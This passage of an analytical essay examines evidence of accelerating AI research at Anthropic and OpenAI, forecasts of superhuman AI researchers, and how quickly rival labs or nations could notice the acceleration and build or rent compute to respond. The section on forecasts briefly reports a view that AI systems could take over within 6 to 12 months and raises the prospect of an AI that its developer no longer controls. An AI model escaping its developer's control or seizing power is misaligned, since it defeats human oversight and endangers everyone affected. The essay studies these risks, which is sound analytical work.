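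The result is very sensitive to the acceleration figure it starts from. Suppose software and compute contributed equally before. METR's low figure of 1.3 then means that software is advancing 1.6 times as fast, which takes about 2.6 times the labor. Its high figure of 3 means that software is advancing five times as fast, which takes 25 times the labor. Neither result allows for ideas getting harder to find. The result also depends on labor's share of research input. If that share is two thirds instead of half, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 falls to about 3 to 5. The calculation is good evidence that labor has sped up by more than the models have, but it cannot establish that the factor is ten.

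Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident than before that progress will accelerate afterwards. He thinks the doubling rules out the strictest form of the objection about experimental compute, though compute shortages could still slow progress later. For followers, this would mean that takeoff starts sooner but *T* is not much shorter.

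### Pretraining loss and time horizons

OpenAI, like Anthropic, showed signs of acceleration. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and later teach it to follow instructions and reason at length. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

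OpenAI tested 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend with one break to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Pachocki also linked levels of loss to abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months on the new trend, compared with roughly three years or more on the old one.

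A sceptical explanation is that OpenAI was making up for lost time. The LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the break. One of the company's leaders described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then have applied this backlog of research to chips it already had, with no special help from AI. The figures are consistent with this, since loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, about as much as the fitted trend gives for the whole period up to February 2026. OpenAI therefore seems to have gained little from pretraining in between. The sevenfold figure compares a burst with an unusually slow period, so it should not be treated as a sevenfold acceleration of AI research.

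Loss also doesn't capture anything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Conversely, METR noticed that OpenAI's loss had broken from its trend while two broader capability indexes had not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

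METR also regularly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. These are largely software tasks whose answers a computer can check.

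Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can implement any experiment but often picks the wrong one is useful to a lab, but cannot yet take over its research.

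### Forecasts after the assessment

Several well-known forecasters changed their minds within days of METR's report. Paul Christiano's change matters most for balance-of-power optimism, because optimists often cite his earlier expectation of a gradual takeoff. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, most followers will not have time to build anything, and they may have to check an AI that its developer no longer controls.

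The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. He answers the objection that AI still can't pose deep questions or invent new fields by saying that AI labs hardly need it to. The labs care whether a training recipe works, and much of their progress comes from persistently combining known ideas. METR's judgment tasks are evidence against him, since choosing what to test is a large part of a researcher's job. But his argument requires only that enough research be checkable for the loop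 to speed up.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave the most detailed forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher, one a company would rather keep than the best human researchers in the world, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply a substantial chance that AI reaches that point within a year of the first superhuman AI researcher.

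The group's methods give dates for a superhuman researcher that differ by more than a year. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending the staff's reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's findings, gives a median of February 2027. This last date deserves the least weight because the restriction keeps only a few unusual runs. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of the acceleration implied by METR's report below 4%. The group could not say with confidence why its model had been wrong.

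Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Others doubt the trend itself. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in spring 2026, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a real acceleration, but a smaller one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said much more work was needed to understand them.

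### How long a takeoff could go unnoticed

Rivals must notice the leader's acceleration before they can mobilize, and noticing it depends largely on evidence that the leader controls. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A rival would need this information to plan a response. METR could still publish its main conclusions, so rivals learned that Anthropic had sped up, but not how it had done so or how long it expected the speedup to continue.

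Even the conclusions came late. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that, according to Anthropic's public risk report, AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, as Brinsa describes, and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's own indicators. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

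Labs also use new models internally before outsiders can test them. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives separate dates for internal access to Mythos Preview and for its release. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but restricted it to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. Rivals therefore knew about Mythos Preview in April, but most could not examine anything comparable for about two months.

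| Development inside the lab | Date | Clear evidence outside | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores begin to rise faster | October 2025 | METR's assessment, November 5, 2026 | About 13 months |
| OpenAI's loss begins to fall faster | February 2026 | Pachocki's post, November 22, 2026 | About 9 months |
| Anthropic's models plausibly cross its early-warning threshold | By July 15, 2026 | METR's review, November 5, 2026 | Nearly 4 months |
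| Anthropic has Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | Public model of the same class, June 9, 2026 | About 2 months or more |

The delay is shorter than 13 months, because Anthropic itself could not have recognized a new trend in its first weeks, but longer than two months, because rivals cannot tell from a strong model alone that research is speeding up. If the leader is as open as these two companies, a reasonable estimate is that four to nine months of a takeoff could pass before rivals had a clear signal. If the takeoff lasted a year, that would be a third to three quarters of it.

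A faster takeoff would be easier to detect for anyone with the data. Dprkay points out that what appear to be two versions of the same model can differ by 1.6 or 1.7 AECI points. Scores now rise by about 29 points a year, up from about 15 on the old trend, so the acceleration adds little more than a point a month and takes time to distinguish from differences of that size. At ten times the old pace, it would add more than 11 points a month. Anthropic would see that almost at once, but its rivals would still have to wait for a release, a leak or an announcement.

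Rivals could wait much longer for evidence of acceleration if the leader preferred secrecy. METR got its data because Anthropic agreed, and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish its loss figures because they gave competitors a clearer picture. Satellites can show a new data center but not a better algorithm. But labs also have commercial reasons to reveal their capabilities. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results by a model it had not released. Patel describes this as a side quest to promote future models. Companies that sell shares to the public must also disclose risks. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and Cotra thinks it had already met it.

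Followers also differ in what they can demand to see. Mowshowitz's earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. A subpoena could give the United States, within weeks, information that a foreign government might get only through spies and a rival firm might not get at all.

### Deciding on an ambiguous sign

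Followers have to believe a signal before they act on it, and there were plenty of signals before November. In June, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. In a recurring test of how much each new model could speed up training code, the speedup had risen from about 3 times to 52 times in a year. According to Patel, Anthropic said in September that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

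Experts underestimated the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz complains that people needed METR to confirm what the labs had already told them. He has a point about the labs' statements, but the public data were ambiguous. He accepts that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a one-time jump. Todd had looked for signs of acceleration in company revenue that spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Combined revenue growth had risen from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of eightfold in 2026, but largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, made up more of the total.

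Outside review helps to settle such doubts but takes time. METR (2026) published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August risk reports in May and November, about three months after each report. In May, METR found the company's evidence inadequate and said the argument had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A government that waits for this kind of review may lose about three months before it begins its formal decision. Firms can move faster. Patel notes that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

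METR's report may itself be the usable sign, in which case it came before the takeoff and *U* is negative. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. If that marks the start of the takeoff, a follower that began to respond in November 2026 would start about eight months before it. A follower that waited for clearer evidence, and got it four to nine months into the takeoff, would start 12 to 17 months after the first. If nostalgebraist is right, the first follower would have responded to a delayed training technique, though it could still use the chips it had bought.

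## How long it takes a follower to build new computing capacity

A follower that decided to respond in November 2026 would next have needed chips and somewhere to run them. It could redirect or rent existing chips, and a government could order its firms to pool theirs, but these options all use the same stock of chips. Enlarging that stock requires building data centers. The largest now draw about a gigawatt (GW) of power, roughly what a million American homes use.

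Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power at the large American sites it tracked. The shortest time was a projection for Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, expected to build in 12 months. Colossus 2 has since passed a gigawatt, so its actual construction time can be used to test how fast a determined builder can go.

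### From bare ground to a gigawatt

Epoch AI dates three events at each site. It dates the start of construction from satellite images or permits that show land being cleared, and first operation from signs of electrical load. Where Epoch has only pictures of a finished building, it assumes 150 days between the roof's completion and first operation, to allow for interior work, server racks and networking, and it assumes a longer gap if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The third event is when the campus as a whole can draw a gigawatt, even if part of it is still under construction. A builder has usually chosen a site, secured the land and won at least some permits before clearing the ground, so Epoch's range leaves out the months spent on those steps.

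According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, xAI started clearing land next to an existing building at the end of February 2025. By early September it had installed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment. By October 19, less than eight months after clearing began, it was probably running a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia chips. It had added a second cluster of the same size by early April 2026, and at least 220,000 more chips by mid-June.

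Much of this speed came from not waiting for the grid. xAI installed natural gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch thinks may have been to get faster approval. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, 18 mobile turbines arrived in the summer of 2025 and seven larger ones were running by September. At the older Colossus 1, the first powered cluster came three months after the first mobile generators. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, also starts on gas and connects to the grid later. The next builder may find fewer turbines to rent. Cleanview lists one rental firm that has committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, two thirds of its order book.

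A builder can order chips on the first day and have them made during construction. In a study of Huawei's production, Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to turn a wafer, the silicon disc that chips are made from, into a finished AI chip. It usually assumes another three or four months from sale to use. So even without a queue, the chips take eight or nine months, about as long as the fastest builders need to get their first buildings running.

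| Step | Approximate time | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Site, land and first permits | Not in Epoch's measurements, but probably months | Orders for chips and turbines |
| On-site gas power | 3 to 4 months once turbines are available | Construction |
| Making and installing chips | 8 to 9 months, plus any queue | All work on the site |
| Land clearing to first chips in use | 8 to 9 months at the fastest sites | Power supply and chip production |
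| Fit-out, within the previous step | 3 to 5 months after the building is up | Work on the next building |
| First chips in use to 1 GW | 6 to 9 months at the fastest sites | Work on further buildings |

Companies' own dates for new computing capacity can be a little early. Amazon began building a campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, in September 2024, and DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that seven of its 30 planned buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI records no computing capacity there until June 2025, nine months after the start. Amazon may have counted buildings before they held working chips.

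### Which sites met their 2026 targets

In November 2025 Epoch listed five American sites that would probably reach a gigawatt in 2026 and gave a month for each. By Epoch's later estimates, none of the sites reached a gigawatt by the month it had given.

The targets were for whole facilities, but the newer figures give IT power, the capacity of the computing equipment alone, so comparing them requires a conversion. To get facility power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by about 1.4 for most others. The ranges below apply both factors to Epoch's site records, its late-November ranking and the changes logged in its *AI data centers updates*. Only the lower factor applies to New Carlisle, which belongs to Amazon.

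| Site | Expected in 2026 | Facility power by later estimates | Reached 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January | About 0.75 GW in early February, 1.1 GW in late March | February or March |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February | 0.6–0.7 GW in early April, 1.1–1.3 GW in mid-June | Between April and June |
| Fayetteville, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March, borderline | 0.8–0.9 GW in late November | Not yet |
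| Prometheus (Meta) | May | 0.8–0.9 GW in late November | Not yet |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July | 1.0–1.2 GW on November 1 | About November 1 |

Some of these conclusions could be wrong, because Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. Prometheus, for example, may already have passed a gigawatt. The three sites that did reach a gigawatt were late by weeks or months, but always less than half a year. Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months instead of 12, and New Carlisle took about 18.

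Other large sites are much slower. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) notes that many are designed to reach full capacity within two years, but Epoch's record of Meta's Hyperion begins in December 2024 and shows no chips running there until January 2028. A follower can therefore expect to take about a year and a half if it builds as quickly as Amazon, and two years or more if it doesn't.

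A follower that broke ground in December 2026 and matched xAI's pace would have its first chips running around August 2027 and a gigawatt between January and April 2028. If Claude is leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, as Benjamin Todd extrapolates, the takeoff would have been under way for more than half a year by the time the follower reached a gigawatt.

### What limits American firms and their allies

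Epoch estimated that a new site typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Its more recent estimates for individual sites are lower. Colossus 2, for example, had cost $35.8 billion when it reached 946 MW of IT power, or about $38 billion per gigawatt.

The richest firms can raise such sums. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes an August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion that found financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It also reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A follower without profits on that scale would have to persuade lenders to fund it before it could order anything.

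A follower would also need a supplier willing to serve it. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100-equivalents by late November, so matching it would take more than 6% of Nvidia's expected 2026 output. That many chips would be hard to get at short notice while memory is scarce. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of the fast memory used in AI chips, is reducing the memory specifications of its 2027 flagship chip because of cost and limited supply.

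Electricity is more of a local problem for the United States than a national one. Epoch projected that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about 5% of the country's generating capacity. Bringing a gigawatt to one place is hard, so builders favor states such as Texas, where gas is plentiful and the rules are light.

Local voters and officials can also block new data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, where OpenAI has a site, and opposition to another site, in Michigan. In November 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire. Such opposition hurts followers more than the leader, because a ban on future projects usually doesn't affect existing ones. A late starter can sometimes take over a project someone else began. OpenAI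 pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Epoch's data now list Microsoft as the owner of an expansion there, with its first chips due in September 2027.

American allies can usually buy Nvidia's chips, but most have less electricity to spare. Thirty gigawatts would be about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Any of the three could support a few gigawatt-scale sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once supercomputing powers, now had only marginal roles in AI supercomputers. It also noted that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because many can be used remotely.

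### China has the power but not the chips

The same 30 GW would be only 2.5% of China's generating capacity. Chinese followers are short of chips because American export controls keep Nvidia's best products and the most advanced chip-making machines out of the country.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They estimate that this is 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch's newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers the share to between 5 and 6%.

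The campus has also grown slowly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working AI building to June 2025, 20 months later. Three such buildings were running by August 2026. They took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, while a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 18 months. Epoch projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by February 2028, which would be less than 8% of the 1.8 million that Colossus 2 should have a year earlier.

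Weaker chips would reduce the benefit of faster construction in China. Huawei's 910C, the main chip at Horinger, performs at about 0.76 H100-equivalents, compared with about 2.5 for the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. Horinger also needs far more electricity for the same work, using about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent compared with about 0.85 at Colossus 2. A Chinese campus with the same IT power as Colossus 2 would therefore have about 40% of its compute.

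Huawei could not quickly fill such a campus either. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and about 60% of what Colossus 2 alone now contains. Many Chinese companies want the same chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Huawei had put aside plans to sell them abroad.

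The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the last of these in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips for that year have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which is suitable for processing a user's prompt but much less so for generating the answer. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

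The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is even more pessimistic, arguing that if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's main estimate that Nvidia makes about 25 times as much compute as Huawei. It fits better with Epoch's estimate of a nearly 200-fold gap when counting only Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM. On either estimate, Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia within a couple of years.

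The Council also calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, Chinese factories would need until at least 2028 or 2029 to supply as much computing power. A change in US export policy could therefore shorten China's mobilization time more than anything Chinese builders can do. But a Chinese follower can hardly plan on such a change, because the leader's own government would have to agree to it.

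The largest known Chinese plan shows the same limits. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a roughly one-gigawatt site at Ulanqab that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, has not confirmed the project. At Horinger's present and projected efficiency, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 400,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. That is at most a third of what Colossus 2 had in November 2026, and supplying the site would take about half of Huawei's output for that year.

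### New chip factories take longer still

A follower that can't buy enough chips has to expand the factories that make them. Davidson and colleagues allowed years for building such factories when they compared feedback loops, and Chinese memory production indicates roughly how many years.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch uses forecasts of 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. That twentyfold increase in three years would be very fast for a factory business. Epoch assumes that Huawei would get 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028. Even then, it calculates, Huawei could make only about a million H100-equivalents a year, fewer than Colossus 2 already has.

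With more memory, the weakness of the processors would become a bigger constraint. In Epoch's model, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM falls from 73-fold to 11-fold between 2026 and 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. To make much denser chips, Huawei's manufacturing partner needs better lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Epoch does not expect China to produce these machines itself until after 2030.

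In an optimistic case, China expands its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia may be making nearly 100 million a year by 2028. Mobilization therefore takes roughly three to five years for a follower that has to develop its own chip supply. The follower would have that much time only if the takeoff were slow or the leader also had to wait for new chips.

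### Rivals can watch each other build

Gigawatt data centers are very hard to hide. AI chips give off so much heat in so little space that most operators put large cooling equipment outdoors, where analysts can count it in satellite images. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye ruled out one of the three zones because its buildings had far fewer cooling towers than the nearly identical buildings in the other zones. They concluded that other buildings were running, based partly on what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower and on the colored ghosts that appear around fans when the blades are turning.

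A leader can therefore see a follower's main effort a year or more before it produces any useful compute. The leader can use that time to expand its own sites or press for tighter export controls. The follower can watch the leader's sites too, but it can't learn anything about the leader's software from them.

Epoch can estimate cooling capacity only roughly from images, and says the real figure can be twice or half its estimate, depending on fan speed. The method works less well at New Carlisle, which *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, by Epoch AI, says has no external cooling equipment. On November 6, 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had revised its view of the mix of chips inside. Images also rarely show who is using the chips. In September, Epoch's database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, though Epoch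 looks for the largest sites first and thinks it has missed few of them.

### The leader keeps growing

A follower that copies today's largest data center will probably not own the largest one when it finishes. Epoch found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If a follower needs 14 months to match the current leader, the record doubles twice in the meantime, and the follower arrives with a quarter of the leader's new size. For a mobilization time of *M* months and a doubling time of *D* months,

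follower's share = 2^(−*M*/*D*)

At the slow end of Epoch's range, with *M* at 3.6 years, the share is little more than 1%.

The growth rate is uncertain because the trend rests on only ten record-setting systems. When Epoch varied its data to allow for errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold growth a year. A follower that took 14 months to build would have 38% of the leader's capacity at the lower rate and 15% at the higher one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months, which would leave the follower with about a third.

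To match the leader by the time its own site is finished, the follower has to build for the leader's future size, which in this example means four times today's record computing capacity. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the site would need less than four times the power. The power record has doubled every ten months, which multiplies it by about 2.6 over 14 months. Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of IT power in late November. A site with 2.6 times that power would need about 3.3 GW and cost $125 billion to $145 billion at Epoch's prices. The follower would have to commit that money before it knew how large the leader would be.

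Followers may be able to narrow the gap in 2027. In June 2026, Epoch forecast that no data center would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which sites at Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would return the size of the largest data center to its trend. A follower that started in June 2026 and took 14 months to match Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100-equivalents would finish in August 2027. If Colossus 2 had by then grown to its planned 1.8 million and nobody else had passed it, the follower would have about 60% of the leader's compute instead of 25%.

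The pause has not begun cleanly, because xAI kept adding chips to Colossus 2, and in late November record capacity was still almost exactly on the seven-month trend. But the expected rebound is also weaker, because in October Epoch cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents. A follower that starts in December 2026 and needs 14 months to match Colossus 2's present size would finish in February 2028. It would then have about 40% of Hyperion's capacity if Meta opens Hyperion on time at the 3.7 million H100-equivalents Epoch forecast in June, or about 65% of Cedar Rapids's capacity if Hyperion is late and Cedar Rapids is the largest site.

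A single site is only a rough proxy for a developer's total compute. Anthropic, for example, uses New Carlisle and both Colossus sites, while SpaceXAI owns the Colossus sites and shares them with others. A follower could match the largest campus and still have much less compute than the leading developer. The shares also count only chips, and in a software takeoff the leader would get more out of each chip every month while the follower was building.

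## Redirecting chips, renting them and copying the leader

A follower that can't wait more than a year for a new data center has quicker options. It can switch its own chips from serving customers to research, rent or take over chips that others already run, and copy the leader's methods or models. These steps can take from hours to a few months. But none adds to the world's supply of chips, and the leader can also redirect and rent chips.

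### Moving chips from customers to research

How much a developer gains by redirecting chips depends on how many it uses to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic kept a larger share for research. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving, so serving took about 40%. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving's share was less than a third in the first half of 2026.

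The switch should take days or weeks, because the hardware stays where it is and only the work changes. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic already has software that assigns jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips in several companies' clouds. Some serving chips may be impossible to reassign, though. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that a developer may not control the chips that run its models inside its cloud partners' own services. Such chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

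Suppose that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, as in Gan's model. For two labs with equally good staff and methods,

follower's speed / leader's speed = √(follower's research compute / leader's research compute)

A developer that goes from using half of its chips for research to using all of them doubles its research compute, and its research becomes √2, or about 1.41, times as fast. Anthropic has at most a third of its compute left to move to research, so its research would become at most 1.22 times as fast. A follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute runs at √0.1, or about 0.32, of the leader's speed. If it doubled its research compute by dropping all its customers, it would reach only about 0.45 of the leader's speed.

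Bigger followers are in a much better position. The table below applies the formula to Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025. It assumes that every lab gives half of its compute to research, except in the last column, where the follower gives all of its compute and OpenAI still gives half.

| Developer | Compute, H100-equivalents | Research speed relative to OpenAI | Speed if it alone drops its customers |
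|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.59 | 0.84 |

By this estimate, Meta's lab could have matched OpenAI's pace within weeks if it had stopped serving its models to users, though matching that pace would not have closed the gap. Google and Meta could also redirect other chips, since they own far more than they allot to their AI labs. However, OpenAI could respond by dropping its own customers, which would restore the original ratio between the two labs. Epoch's estimates also have wide ranges, and the plausible range for Meta's lab is 0.6 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

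The square-root relationship is uncertain. If compute for experiments were the only limit on research, speed would rise in proportion to compute. A lab that went from using half its chips for research to using all of them would double its speed, but a follower with a tenth of the leader's research compute would run at only a tenth of the leader's speed. So if research depends more on compute, a large follower gains more by redirecting chips, but a small one has less chance of keeping up.

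Redirecting chips also costs a lot of revenue. Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. If it had moved all its serving chips to research for those three months and progress had sped up by 22%, it would have gained about 20 extra days of progress and lost more than $800 million in revenue for each day gained.

A rich developer could afford to cut off its customers for a while. On September 30 Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It owed $69.8 billion over the next 12 months under its purchase and lease contracts. If those payments replaced its present compute bill and its other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, it would spend about $100 billion a year, and the money would last about a year and a half without any revenue. The contracts would still bind it after that. Kahn (2026), in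 *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. They would have little reason to return to a supplier that had cut them off. Cutting them off would also show rivals within hours that something had changed, giving them the sign they needed.

### Renting chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five labs in the table together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In principle, that left plenty for a follower to rent.

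Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how quickly a developer can start using another company's chips. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two Memphis sites. According to Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, the deal covered more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts, due online within the month. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, which describes capacity increasing over May and June. One to two months from signing to use is therefore realistic when the chips are already running, though negotiations take extra time.

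If each chip counts as at least one H100-equivalent, Colossus 1 added nearly a fifth or more to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had used all of Colossus 1 for research and nothing else had changed since then, its research compute would have grown by about 30% and its research speed by about 14%. But the company had customers waiting, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that the deal would let it raise usage limits on its products.

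Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Short-term compute costs more, and in the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on it, about half of its compute bill. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that the company earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter and made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter it earned $1.72 per dollar, by Sacra's figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it returned to an operating loss that quarter.

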